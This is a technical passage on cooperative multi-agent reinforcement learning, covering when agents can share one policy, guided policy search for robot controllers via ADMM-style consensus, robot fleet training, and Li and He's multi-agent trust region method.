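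The proof has three steps. First, the observation functions lose no information, so agents can base any policy on their views instead of the raw state. Next, if states s and s′ differ only in that agents i and j have traded places, then by the second condition they are the same problem with the names exchanged, so some optimal team policy has agent j do in s′ exactly what agent i does in s. Finally, by the third condition, agent j's view of s′ is the same as agent i's view of s, so the two agents respond in the same way to the same view. This holds for every pair of agents and every state, so all the agents can use one policy function.

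Cooperative navigation, a standard test task, illustrates the conditions. N agents move around a plane and must cover N landmarks without colliding. Each agent's local state consists of its position and velocity and the landmarks' positions, and each action is a change in velocity. The physics and the rewards treat all agents alike. Each agent observes its own position and velocity, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to itself. It could work out the full state from this information. Two agents near different landmarks have different observations, so a single policy can send them to different landmarks.

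According to Chen and colleagues, this class also includes the StarCraft scenarios in which all friendly units are of one type, drones that watch an area together, and football teams without the goalkeeper. It excludes a version of the navigation task in which half the agents are small and fast and half are big and slow. Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots in which each agent controls some of one robot's joints, can also fall outside it.

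The theorem needs one further condition, and it is enough that no two agents ever have the same local state. If two agents do, swapping them leaves the overall state unchanged, and the middle step of the proof fails because it would require them to act alike. Suppose two agents always have the same local state and earn 1 only when they press different buttons. This game meets the other three conditions. With separate policies, one agent can press left and the other right, so they earn 1 every time. With a shared policy that presses left with probability θ, they earn 2θ(1 − θ) on average, which is at most 1/2. Physical robots meet the further condition because they cannot be in the same place. Even so, a network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so two robots that are almost in the same place may find it hard to separate.

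The theorem also assumes full observability, meaning that each agent's view contains the whole state. If each agent on the strip of three squares sees only its own square, a shared policy has to assign one button to each square, so at least two squares get the same button. When all pairs of squares are equally likely, the agents stand on two such squares at least a third of the time, so they earn at most 2/3 on average. Choosing buttons at random does not help, because the expected reward is linear in the probability for each square. Separate policies still earn 1, because agent 1 can always press left and agent 2 can always press right.

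The theory assumes that every agent sees everything. Real robots seldom do, and in the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, which simulated teams of 15 and 30 agents, each agent saw only its ten nearest teammates. They compared training with and without a step that averages the agents' policies. Averaging always helped with their own method, which limits how much the agents communicate. It sometimes hurt when every agent exchanged information with every other, which is closer to the conditions of the theory, for example in a predator-prey task. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents with the same policy explore less and settle on a worse solution. This is consistent with the no-loss theorem, which concerns the best shared policy that exists, not the one that training finds.

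### An exponential loss

Kuba and colleagues give an example where sharing a policy performs very badly. An even number N of agents each choose 0 or 1 once, with nothing to observe. The team earns a reward of 1 if the first half of the agents all play 0 and the second half all play 1, or vice versa, and 0 otherwise.

With separate policies the team can earn 1, since each agent simply plays its part of one of the two patterns. Under a shared policy every agent plays 0 with the same probability θ. Either pattern then has probability θ^(N/2) · (1 − θ)^(N/2), so the expected reward is

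J(θ) = 2 · [θ(1 − θ)]^(N/2).

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best shared policy therefore earns

2 · (1/4)^(N/2) = 2/2^N = 1/2^(N−1).

The best shared policy has each agent flip a fair coin, which is the same as acting completely at random. With N agents it earns 2/2^N of the optimum, or 1/8 for four agents and 1/512 for ten. A shared policy without randomness earns nothing, because all the agents then make the same choice. The numerator is 2 because the game has two winning patterns. Chen and colleagues restate the game with only one, for which the best shared policy would earn 1/2^N.

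With two agents, this is the game for which the proof of the no-loss theorem fails. With four or more, the agents are not interchangeable, because agents 1 and 2 have to match while agents 1 and N have to differ. This accounts for much of the loss. If the team earned 1 whenever exactly half of the agents played 0, regardless of which half, a shared policy in which each agent flips its own fair coin would win 6 times in 16 (about 38%) with four agents and 252 times in 1,024 (about 25%) with ten. The win rate would fall roughly in proportion to 1/√N instead of exponentially.

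The loss comes from requiring identical policies, so consensus training cannot avoid it. Even if ADMM worked perfectly on this game, it could only bring every copy to the best common policy, which is to flip a coin.

Kuba and colleagues also tested parameter sharing on simulated robots. Their algorithm, HATRPO, gives each agent its own policy, updates the agents one at a time and limits the KL divergence of each update. They compared it with a version that shares parameters on two Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, one with two agents and one with six. The shared version's training was more variable and its final policies were worse, and the gap was larger with six agents. It still beat MAPPO, a widely used form of PPO in which the agents share information during training. The game shows the same effect in an extreme form, since real tasks rarely give no reward for every near miss.

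### Giving each agent a number

The usual fix is to add each agent's number to its input. In the game above, the rule "play 0 if your number is at most N/2, and otherwise play 1" earns the full reward for any N, and all agents can share it.

Terry and colleagues show that a single policy can reproduce every agent's optimal policy if each agent's number is attached to its observations. No two agents can then receive the same observation, so the observation identifies the agent and the shared policy can do what that agent's own policy would do. They extend the method to agents with different numbers of actions by making the output as long as the longest action list and ignoring the entries that an agent cannot use.

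When each agent's number is part of the network's input, agents with equal weights can still behave differently. If the network is large enough, requiring equal weights doesn't restrict the team's behaviour, but each copy has to contain the behaviour of the whole team. This makes consensus training harder, because agent i gathers experience only under its own number and its copy learns what the other agents should do only through the central step.

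An agent's number usually enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this limits how differently the agents can behave, because the vector adds a fixed offset for each agent to the first hidden layer and the agents share everything after that. The input also grows by one entry with every agent.

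*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested how well numbers work in two games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. Each episode lasted ten steps, and all agents saw the team's previous actions. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs with REINFORCE, where 1 is the best possible.

| Agents | Different actions: separate policies | Shared | Shared with number | Same action: separate policies | Shared | Shared with number |
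|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

A shared policy that isn't given each agent's number is perfect when agents should act alike and very poor when they should differ, as the theory predicts. Separate policies do poorly when agents should act alike, because 16 independent learners almost never settle on a common action. A shared policy that is given the number should in principle solve both games, but with 16 agents it earned only 0.13 in one and 0.55 in the other.

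Tessera and colleagues trace much of the failure to conflict between the agents' gradients. When two agents see the same thing but should act differently, their updates push the shared weights in opposing directions. When the network was given only the agent's number and no observations, the conflict almost disappeared and the reward in the different-actions game rose. They propose a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the agent's number and produces a full set of policy weights for that agent. All agents share the hypernetwork, so in consensus training its copies would have to agree. In a task where four agents had to spread out, it matched separate policies, while an ordinary shared policy given the agent's number struggled. On a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, it was the only method with a shared policy network that learned stably.

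A bigger network does not seem to be a substitute for a better design. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares separate policies for each phase of a task with a single policy with a clock. As the number of phases rose, the single policy got steadily worse, while the separate ones did not. Wider networks did not close the gap, and eight layers did worse than six.

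The paper does not attribute the problem to opposing gradients, however. It reports that the gradients' cosine similarity, a measure of how well they align, fell from 0.675 with 2 phases to 0.195 with 20. If M gradients of equal length are at right angles to each other, the cosine between any one of them and their sum is 1/√M, which is 0.71 for 2 phases and 0.22 for 20. The measured values are close to these, so the phases' gradients mostly pointed in unrelated directions. A shared update then makes less progress on each phase as phases are added, even if it does not undo what the others have learned. Tessera and colleagues did find opposing gradients, but in a game that requires different actions in response to the same observation.

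### Where sharing has helped and hurt

The main argument for sharing is that every agent's experience trains the same weights. *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption* (2026) uses one policy for all the hubs of a freight network, with the hub's identity as an input. This multiplies the training data from each episode by the number of hubs, without extra simulation. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that n separate networks require learning n policies instead of one. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) explains the gain using learning theory. Sharing can only shrink the set of possible team policies, and a smaller set takes less data to search. By its analysis, though, the gain affects only constant factors.

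Sharing a policy can also prevent agents from working against each other. Kuba and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. If the means are −0.25 and 0.25, the expected reward is −0.0625. Agent 1 gains by raising its mean and agent 2 by lowering its own. If both move by one unit at once, the most a KL limit of 0.5 allows, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to −0.56. Either move alone would have raised it to 0.19. Kuba and colleagues solve this by updating the agents in turn. A shared policy also avoids the problem, because with a common mean μ the expected reward is μ² and both agents gain from the same change.

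Recent experiments mostly support the view that sharing helps similar agents and hurts different ones. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, compared a single shared network with separate networks over five runs per task. Sharing did better in a foraging game and in a randomised version of the StarCraft tasks, where agents typically do the same thing, such as attack the nearest enemy. Separate networks did better on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where one agent may control the front legs and another the hind legs. Their own method, which shares most of the network and lets each agent switch parts of it on or off, was competitive on both kinds of task.

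However, agents that differ in some ways can still share a policy without much loss. Kuba and colleagues note that methods with shared parameters win every game on most StarCraft maps, including some outside the homogeneous class, where the friendly units are of different types. One likely reason is that the observations include each unit's type, which works much like an agent number. In Tessera and colleagues' navigation tasks, a shared policy given an agent number kept up with separate policies for teams of two and four, even when each agent had its own goal. They credit the task's frequent rewards. *CocoRNA* (2026), which divides the design of an RNA molecule among several agents, reports that sharing lowered performance only slightly.

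Sharing one policy can also fail when the agents never affect each other. *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026) trains six agents on copies of standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. It finds that earlier studies made the copies too similar to be a useful test, since one policy could do well on all of them. In its own version, three of the six agents work in a mirrored environment that reverses their actions, so the correct push for one half of the team is wrong for the other half in the same state. No shared policy can succeed there unless its input shows which environment it is in.

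Some drawbacks of sharing parameters appear only when policies are tested under disturbance. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and voltage control. The experiments changed one training choice at a time, including whether agents share parameters, and tested the policies under 13 kinds of disturbance, such as noisy observations or a teammate that acts at random. Sharing was among the standard practices that could make policies less robust. Most of the studies above compare returns in an undisturbed simulator, which would not reveal this.

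Exploration may also cause trouble. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that share one network and sometimes try random actions to learn. It reports that cooperative and selfish behaviour become harder to tell apart in the network's internal representation. To test whether sharing is responsible, it limits sharing to groups, so agents still pool some experience but the whole team need not be identical.

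## How does guided policy search train one robot controller from many local ones?

Guided policy search, which Levine and Koltun introduced in 2013, trains a robot's neural-network policy to imitate several much simpler controllers. Each controller learns the task from one starting condition, such as one position of a bottle, and an equality constraint requires all of them to act as the network would. The method therefore applies consensus to the policies' behaviour instead of their weights.

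The main purpose of guided policy search was to reduce the time needed on the robot. Levine, Finn and colleagues note in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) that trial-and-error methods generally struggle with policies of more than about 100 parameters. Their network had 92,000 parameters and turned camera images directly into motor torques for one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot.

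### The constrained problem

Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and ℓ(τ) its total cost. With N starting conditions and a simple controller pᵢ for each, the problem is to

minimise E₁[ℓ(τ)] + … + E_N[ℓ(τ)], where Eᵢ is the average over attempts by pᵢ,

subject to pᵢ(a|s) = π_θ(a|s) for every controller i, state s and action a.

When the constraint holds, every controller behaves like the network, so the sum is N times the network's average cost over the starting conditions. In ADMM terms, the controllers are the local copies, and the network takes the place of the consensus variable z. The network's weights θ appear only in the constraint, so training the network is supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples of correct answers.

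The controllers have a different form from the network, so the two can match only in behaviour. In the version by Levine and colleagues, a controller draws its action at step t from a normal distribution with mean K_t s + k_t and covariance C_t. The vector k_t is a planned action, the matrix K_t corrects it when the state s departs from the plan, and C_t sets the amount of random variation. A five-second movement with 20 commands a second needs 100 sets of K_t, k_t and C_t.

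This kind of controller works only near its own trajectory, but a robot can learn it quickly. On tasks such as stacking toy bricks and screwing caps onto bottles, the PR2 needed 20 to 25 attempts per controller. Learning took about ten minutes, and the robot was moving for three or four of them.

The controllers can also use information that the network will not have. During training, the PR2's left arm usually held the target object in known positions, and the controllers received each position as part of the state. The network received only the camera image and the controlled arm's configuration, so it could later work with objects whose positions nobody had measured.

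### What happens in one round

The robot first runs each controller a few times from that controller's starting condition and records the states, actions and camera images. The network does not control the robot at this stage, which avoids running a half-trained network on physical hardware.

The algorithm then uses the recordings to estimate the dynamics, meaning how an action changes the state. For each step it fits a linear formula by regression:

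next state ≈ F s + G a + f.

A linear formula is a poor general description of an arm touching a bottle, but it is good enough close to a trajectory that the robot has just followed. A handful of attempts doesn't provide enough data to fit a formula with up to 32 state variables and 7 torques, so Levine and colleagues first fit a rougher model to the data from all time steps and several recent rounds. They then use that model as the starting point for the regression at each time step.

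The local step improves each controller on this model. Its objective, summed over the time steps, is the average of

ℓ(s, a) + y·a + ρ D(pᵢ‖π_θ),

where y is the dual variable for that controller and step, and D is measured in the states the controller visits. A separate limit keeps the new controller close to its previous version, because the linear model becomes unreliable further away. With linear dynamics and a quadratic approximation of the cost, a standard method called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) solves this problem efficiently. It works backwards from the last step and calculates the best action at each step as a linear function of the state, taking into account the cost of everything that follows.

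The central step trains the network to match all the controllers in the recorded states. For normal distributions, D(π_θ‖pᵢ) contains a squared error between the network's mean action and the controller's, weighted by the inverse of the controller's covariance C_t. Levine and colleagues point out that this inverse equals the curvature of the cost from that step onwards. The network therefore has to match a controller closely where a deviation would greatly increase the cost, and only loosely elsewhere.

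When the controllers disagree, this weighting matters because a plain average can miss the joint optimum, as in the earlier two-agent example. The curvature matrix is too large to compute for a network's weights, but for seven torques it has only 49 entries. The weighted average is exact only for a single decision with a quadratic cost, whereas a robot's early actions change the states it reaches later.

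The dual step then updates

y ← y + αρ (mean action of pᵢ − mean action of π_θ).

If a controller pushes harder than the network, y rises, which raises the penalty on pushing for the controller and lowers it for the network. Levine and colleagues set the step size α to 0.1, which they found more stable than the step of 1 that ordinary ADMM takes. The algorithm repeats the local, central and dual steps on the same recordings before the robot moves again.

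The exact constraint covers infinitely many states and actions, and each would need its own dual variable. Levine and colleagues instead use one dual variable per joint and time step, applied to the mean action. For a seven-joint arm and 100 time steps, that is 700 numbers per controller, compared with 92,000 if the constraint applied to the network's weights. They acknowledge that this is a drastic simplification, but found it more stable than also constraining the spread of the actions, which is hard to estimate from few attempts. The KL penalty still discourages differences in spread.

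### Why imitation alone can fail

It would be simpler to train the controllers separately and then train the network once to copy them, but one problem is that errors compound. A small mistake by the network puts the robot in a state that the controllers never visited, where its next action is likely to be worse. A network that makes a serious mistake in 1% of its decisions makes at least one in about 63% of 100-step movements.

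DAgger, an imitation method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, deals with compounding errors by letting the network act and then recording what the teacher would have done in the states the network reached. But it leaves the teacher unchanged, and its guarantee assumes that the network can copy any teacher to within a limited error.

*Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (Montgomery and Levine, 2016) tests a task where that assumption fails. A simulated arm must insert a peg into a hole that can be in any of four positions. The local controllers are given the hole's position, but the network is not. Each controller would naturally move straight to its own hole position. A network trained to copy all four controllers receives the same input at the start of each movement, so it learns roughly the average of their directions, which may not lead to any of the four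 positions.

Under the constraint, the penalty and the dual variables steer each controller away from a straight path to its own hole, because the network cannot produce that path. The controllers have to find a movement that a single network can reproduce and that works for every hole. In a similar simulated task, Levine and colleagues obtained a policy that slid the peg along the surface until it met the slot. It succeeded at the four training positions and at four new ones. A controller that knew the position of its hole could have moved there directly, but the single policy had to search.

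### Ways to enforce agreement

In 2014, Levine and Koltun limited the KL divergence between the local controllers and the network. They enforced the limit by dual gradient descent, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier in proportion to the violation. This made the controllers' optimisation non-convex and slower. Levine and colleagues later found that the 2014 method performed much like their own version, which was substantially faster and easier to implement.

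Mordatch and Todorov, also in 2014, used ordinary ADMM with a quadratic penalty. Their method needs known dynamics and applies only to deterministic systems and policies. Two policies can choose the same action in a given state but react differently when something disturbs that state, so the method also needs penalties on the policy's gradient.

Levine and colleagues used Bregman ADMM, which Wang and Banerjee had introduced in 2014. It replaces ADMM's quadratic penalty with a Bregman divergence, one of a family of measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², so the penalty is the usual quadratic one with weight ρ/σ². In general, the KL divergence also compares how the policies vary, so the method does not need Mordatch and Todorov's extra terms.

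KL divergence is convex in its first argument, so Levine and colleagues always put the distribution they are optimising first. They use D(pᵢ‖π_θ) in the local step and D(π_θ‖pᵢ) in the central step.

Bregman ADMM still needs a careful choice of ρ. Levine and colleagues start at 0.01. In each iteration they double ρ at time steps where the divergence is above average, and halve it where the divergence is at least two standard deviations below the average. If ρ rises too quickly, the controllers become "locked" to the network and can hardly improve, as in the numerical example with ρ = 100.

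The local controllers can be recomputed during each attempt. Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, trained a network to fly a simulated quadcopter, which a bad controller can easily crash. They kept Bregman ADMM but used model predictive control, which continually replans the path from the vehicle's current state. The planner's objective included the dual variables and the KL penalty, so it avoided actions that the network was unlikely to take. After training, the network could fly using only onboard sensors, with much less computation than the planner.

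### The mirror-descent version

Montgomery and Levine removed the dual variables and the penalty. Their round has two steps:

local step: pᵢ ← argmin Eᵢ[ℓ(τ)] subject to D(pᵢ‖π_θ) ≤ ε

central step: θ ← argmin Σᵢ D(π_θ‖pᵢ)

In Bregman ADMM, each controller improves on its own previous version, while the penalty and the dual variables gradually pull it towards the network. In the mirror-descent version, each controller starts from the network's current behaviour and may move only a limited distance from it, set by ε. The network is then trained to match the controllers as closely as possible. The next round starts from the updated network, so the algorithm does not need dual variables to keep a running record of disagreement.

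Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent that uses a divergence to limit each step. When only some solutions are allowed, it then moves to the nearest allowed one. In guided policy search, the allowed solutions are the behaviours the network can produce, and imitation moves to the nearest of them. Montgomery and Levine show that guided policy search is exactly mirror descent, and that the network improves steadily, if the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the supervised step finds its optimum. With real robots and neural networks the imitation is only approximate, but they also bound the extra cost this can cause.

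One of two rules adjusts ε automatically. The "classic" rule reduces ε when a controller's real cost is higher than the linear model predicted. The "global" rule compares the prediction with the network's cost instead, so it also reduces ε when the network fails to reproduce what the controllers achieved.

### Results in simulation and on one robot

Montgomery and Levine compared their method with Bregman ADMM on three simulated tasks. The easiest was steering a point around obstacles, and all the methods did about equally well on it. The other two were peg insertion tasks. In one, the network knew the position of the hole, and there were nine possible positions. In the other, the blind version, it did not know the position, and there were four. Each round used five attempts per position. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units. The table gives the percentage of successful insertions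 over three training runs. In two columns the local controllers made the training attempts, and in two the network did.

| Task | Round | Bregman ADMM | Controllers act, classic rule | Controllers act, global rule | Network acts, classic rule | Network acts, global rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 6 | 52 | 63 | 22 | 48 | 33 |
| Peg | 9 | 52 | 78 | 74 | 78 | 81 |
| Peg | 12 | 78 | 71 | 93 | 93 | 85 |
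| Blind peg | 6 | 50 | 58 | 25 | 33 | 25 |
| Blind peg | 9 | 58 | 75 | 50 | 58 | 33 |
| Blind peg | 12 | 75 | 83 | 92 | 58 | 58 |

After three rounds, every method had a success rate of zero on both peg tasks. By the twelfth, when the controllers acted, the mirror-descent version with the global rule had the best result on the blind task and tied for the best on the ordinary one. Montgomery and Levine conclude that their method consistently beats Bregman ADMM on the blind task when the controllers act. Their figures support this for the classic rule, but the global rule was behind Bregman ADMM until after the ninth round. When the network acted, their method finished behind Bregman ADMM on the blind task.

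These differences are small in absolute terms. Each blind-peg figure comes from only 12 insertions, across four positions and three runs, so the gap between 75% and 92% is two successes.

The mirror-descent version has a clearer advantage in ease of use. Bregman ADMM needs an initial penalty weight, a schedule for changing it, a step size for the dual variables and a limit on how far the controllers can move. Montgomery and Levine searched for the best combination of these settings before running the comparison. Their own method needs only an initial ε, and that choice matters less because the method adjusts ε automatically.

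Levine and colleagues tested the Bregman ADMM version on the PR2 robot, which had to hang a coat hanger on a rack, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, place the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. The table gives the success rates of the trained networks and the number of attempts the robot made in training.

| Task | Training positions | New positions | With visual clutter | Training attempts |
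|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 156 |
| Shape cube | 96% | 92% | 88% | 171 |
| Toy hammer | 91% | 87% | 78% | 240 |
| Bottle cap | 89% | 83% | 63% | 288 |

Each network took three to four hours to train, but the robot spent only about 15 minutes of that carrying out attempts. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because Levine and colleagues did not test imitation alone on the PR2. The other networks they tested differed in how they learned to process images. The networks failed when the background changed drastically or when other objects partly hid the target, and Levine and colleagues suggested training on several robots in different places as one remedy.

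### Four arms and four doors

Yahya and colleagues tried that remedy with the door-opening arms. They first measured in simulation how much time several robots would save. Seven-joint arms had to move their grippers to a given position. The researchers trained the network on eight target positions with Bregman ADMM and tested it on four others. They compared the standard algorithm, in which the robots wait while the network trains, with asynchronous versions that had one, four and eight workers.

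Each asynchronous round improved the policy slightly less than a standard one. The controllers were adjusting to an out-of-date network, and the network was learning from old recordings, although the algorithm reweighted these to compensate. But the rounds were shorter, so with several workers the policy reached a given level of performance much sooner, though it needed slightly more attempts in total.

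In the real experiment, the doors had different handles and positions. Each arm had an over-the-shoulder camera, whose exact position nobody had measured. The team used three handle designs in training and kept a fourth for the test. A motion sensor on the far side of each door measured how well it opened. A person first guided each arm through the movement by hand to initialise its local controller.

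The controllers used PI² (policy improvement with path integrals) instead of a linear model of the dynamics, because contact with a door handle makes the dynamics abrupt. PI² gives each recorded attempt a weight proportional to exp(−S/η), where S is the remaining cost and η sets how strongly the method favours low-cost attempts. It then moves the controller towards the weighted average.

The team trained the image-processing layers in advance to locate doors and grippers, then kept them fixed. They ran four rounds of Bregman ADMM with the doors in fixed positions, then 16 rounds of the mirror-descent version, moving each door randomly before every round. Bregman ADMM needs a persistent controller and dual variables for each starting condition. The mirror-descent version can use a controller for a single round, so every round can have new conditions.

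They tested the final network 50 times on each robot with the unseen door, at a range of positions and angles. All four robots opened the door in most trials. They then moved the camera on one robot. The success rate was 52% with the camera 5 cm lower and 54% with it 4 cm further from the door. The policy trained on a single robot and door had failed both tests.

This comparison supports training on varied experience, but it gives little evidence about the constraint's effect. The single-robot policy was trained on only one door, and Yahya and colleagues did not test a network trained by ordinary means on all four robots' recordings. The constraint tied the local controllers to the network, not the robots' machines to each other. The machines shared the network's weights through the central server.

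Yahya and colleagues assumed that all the robots could carry out the same policy, and therefore that they were physically similar. For groups of different robots, they suggested splitting each policy into a shared part and a private part.

### How robot fleets train now

Recent robot fleets also pool experience to train one network, but they don't use the local controllers or the constraint. Most start with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and has already been trained on recordings from many robots.

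In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one such policy with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including making tea and restocking groceries. The robots sent their attempts, along with occasional human corrections, to a central learner. The learner estimated how likely each action was to lead to success, adjusted the policy towards better actions and regularly sent the new version back to the robots. The average success rate reached 95%, usually after a few hours of robot time. Wang, Li and colleagues describe earlier large-scale systems as also using distributed robots to collect experience and a central learner for training.

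*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system with up to 96 robots. People first demonstrated each task, then corrected the robots as they worked, in a variant of DAgger. The robots then practised without new corrections, while operators only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The policy trained by imitating successful attempts, with extra weight on moments that resembled those leading up to a failure. On each of five tasks, it succeeded in 93% to 99% of 120 trials on robots not used in training. For packing a phone into its box, the success rate rose from 79% to 98%.

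Varied experience still matters. With the time per robot fixed, 16 robots reached 87% on the phone-packing task and 96 reached 98%. On three harder tasks, training with human corrections from one robot could leave the policy worse than before. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Even with the later method, eight robots were too few to improve the policy on two of the tasks.

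Robots in this system may briefly run different versions of the policy, but only because some have not yet received the latest one. In a 16-robot test, updating the robots every 500 training steps gave the highest success rate, 87%, compared with 80% for every 1,500 steps and 75% for every 100. The interval affects how fresh the data are in this system. In a consensus method, it also affects how much the copies of the policy differ.

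Sending raw data is practical for this system because the robots share a fast network link. Each robot records one phone-packing attempt about every four minutes, and each recording takes up 1.58 gigabytes. Together, the 96 robots produce about 5 gigabits a second, a sixth of the capacity of their 30-gigabit link to the cloud servers. Pooling raw data would be much harder for robots scattered across homes with ordinary connections.

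*AIRoA MoMa* (2026) pools data on a larger scale. Operators remotely controlled 56 Toyota robots at eight sites and recorded more than 80,000 hours of work. The developers continued pre-training an existing model on 15,952 hours from the fleet.

The constraint probably disappeared because the starting point changed. Guided policy search needed it because the teachers were separate controllers that could do things the network could not copy. In the 96-robot system, the network starts out fairly competent and learns mostly from its own successful attempts, which it can reproduce and which cover the states it reaches. Guided policy search also needs the full state during training, which is easy to supply for a bottle in the robot's other hand but much harder for a shirt the robot is folding.

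Robots still use consensus ADMM to agree on plans. In *ADMM-Based Safety-Critical Distributed NMPC for Cooperative Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), several four-legged robots carry one load. Each robot keeps its own copy of the load's predicted path and the forces on it, and a limited number of ADMM rounds moves the copies toward agreement. *ACLM* (2026) uses consensus ADMM in the same way for robots that walk while jointly handling an object.

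*Sampling at Scale* (2026) also uses ADMM within each robot's plan, to reconcile a trajectory that satisfies the robot's dynamics with a local copy that satisfies the other constraints. The penalty draws the two together. In all three systems, the variables that must agree describe a movement, and the robots do not have to share a policy.

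## How can agents with private rewards and different observations use consensus?

In guided policy search, one network must do the job of every controller. Members of a team often have different roles, observations and rewards, so one set of behaviour may not suit them all. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Li and He, 2020) applies consensus to such teams by giving each agent its own model of the whole team's policy, with probabilities for every member's actions. Each agent trains its model on its own reward, but acts only on the part that covers its own actions. The constraint requires the models to agree about what each agent does, so the agents can still behave differently from one another.

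The team aims to maximise the expected sum of its members' returns. Agent i receives only its own reward, which may depend on every agent's actions, and does not see the others' rewards.

### Trust region policy optimisation

The method builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 for a single learner. TRPO improves a policy in small steps, using data that the current policy π collected. The new policy π′ maximises

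E[ (π′(a|s) / π(a|s)) · A(s, a) ], subject to an average KL divergence D(π‖π′) below δ.

The advantage A(s, a) is how much more return the agent expects after action a in state s than it gets from that state on average. The ratio corrects for using data from the old policy. If the old policy chose an action 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 30% of the time, each recorded instance counts 1.5 times. The limit δ keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for estimates from the recorded data to remain reasonably accurate.

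### Splitting the team's update

For a team, a is the list of all N agents' actions, and the team's advantage is the sum of the agents' own advantages, A₁ + … + A_N. Agent i can estimate Aᵢ from its own rewards. The ratio is harder to estimate because it depends on every agent's policy.

Agent i therefore uses its model πᵢ of the whole team. Let Rᵢⱼ be the factor by which agent i's model changes the probability of agent j's recorded action. Li and He give agent i the objective

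E[ Rᵢ₁ · Rᵢ₂ · … · Rᵢ_N · Aᵢ(s, a) ]

and require R₁ⱼ = R₂ⱼ = … = R_Nⱼ for every agent j. All the models must change the probability of agent j's action by the same factor.

They prove that the N local problems together are then equivalent to the TRPO update for the whole team:

1. The agents choose their actions independently once they know the state, so the ratio for a joint action is the product of the ratios for the individual actions.
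2. Under the constraint, Rᵢⱼ equals Rⱼⱼ, the change in the policy that agent j really follows. Replacing every factor in this way turns agent i's product into the true joint ratio, which is the same for all agents.
3. The common ratio then factors out of the sum of the local objectives and leaves the ratio times A₁ + … + A_N, which is the team's objective.
4. For independent actions, the KL divergence of the joint policy is the sum of the individual divergences, so the limit δ splits into a sum as well.

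Suppose two agents each press left half the time, and their new policies press left 60% and 80% of the time. A recorded pair of left presses should then count 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92 times. If both agents' models include both new policies, the pair contributes 1.92(A₁ + A₂). If agent 1's model still has agent 2 pressing left half the time, the pair contributes 1.2A₁ + 1.92A₂, which gives agent 1's reward too little weight.

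The constraint applies only to the ratios of new to old probabilities, so the equivalence also requires the models to agree at the start. Suppose agent 2 can press left or right, and agent 1's model gives left a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7. The new probabilities must sum to 1 under both the model and the true policy, so the ratios L and R for left and right must satisfy 0.5L + 0.5R = 1 and 0.7L + 0.3R = 1. The only solution is L = R = 1, so agent 2's policy cannot change. If the models start out equal, equal ratios keep them equal.

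Kuba and colleagues object that Li and He's method requires every agent to change the probability of its own action by the same factor, which, like parameter sharing, greatly limits the possible policies. Li and He's constraint is weaker than that, because it compares different agents' models of one agent's action. When every agent sees the full state and the models start out equal, the constraint rules out no combination of individual policies.

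### When agents see different things

The restriction starts to matter when agents observe only part of the state. Li and He replace the state s in agent i's model with agent i's own observation. They present this as an approximation, which is close when the agents' observations, such as long histories, determine the state.

When the observations fall short of that, the constraint can stop an agent from using what only it can see. Suppose agent 2 sees a light that is red or green, agent 1 does not, and agent 2 starts by pressing left half the time whatever the colour. Agent 1's model cannot depend on the colour, so its ratio for a left press by agent 2 is the same for red and green. Agent 2's ratio must equal agent 1's, so agent 2 cannot learn to respond to the light. In practice the agents meet the constraint only approximately, so agent 2 may learn some response, but the penalty discourages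 this.

Li and He also replace the team's limit δ with a limit of δ/N on each agent's whole model. This guarantees that the team stays within δ, but it is stricter than necessary. If the models agree, each model's divergence equals that of the joint policy, so the joint policy's divergence is also limited to δ/N. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a team of 12 takes steps about 3.5 times shorter than δ would allow. Kuba and colleagues criticise the δ/N limit as unsuitable for large teams.

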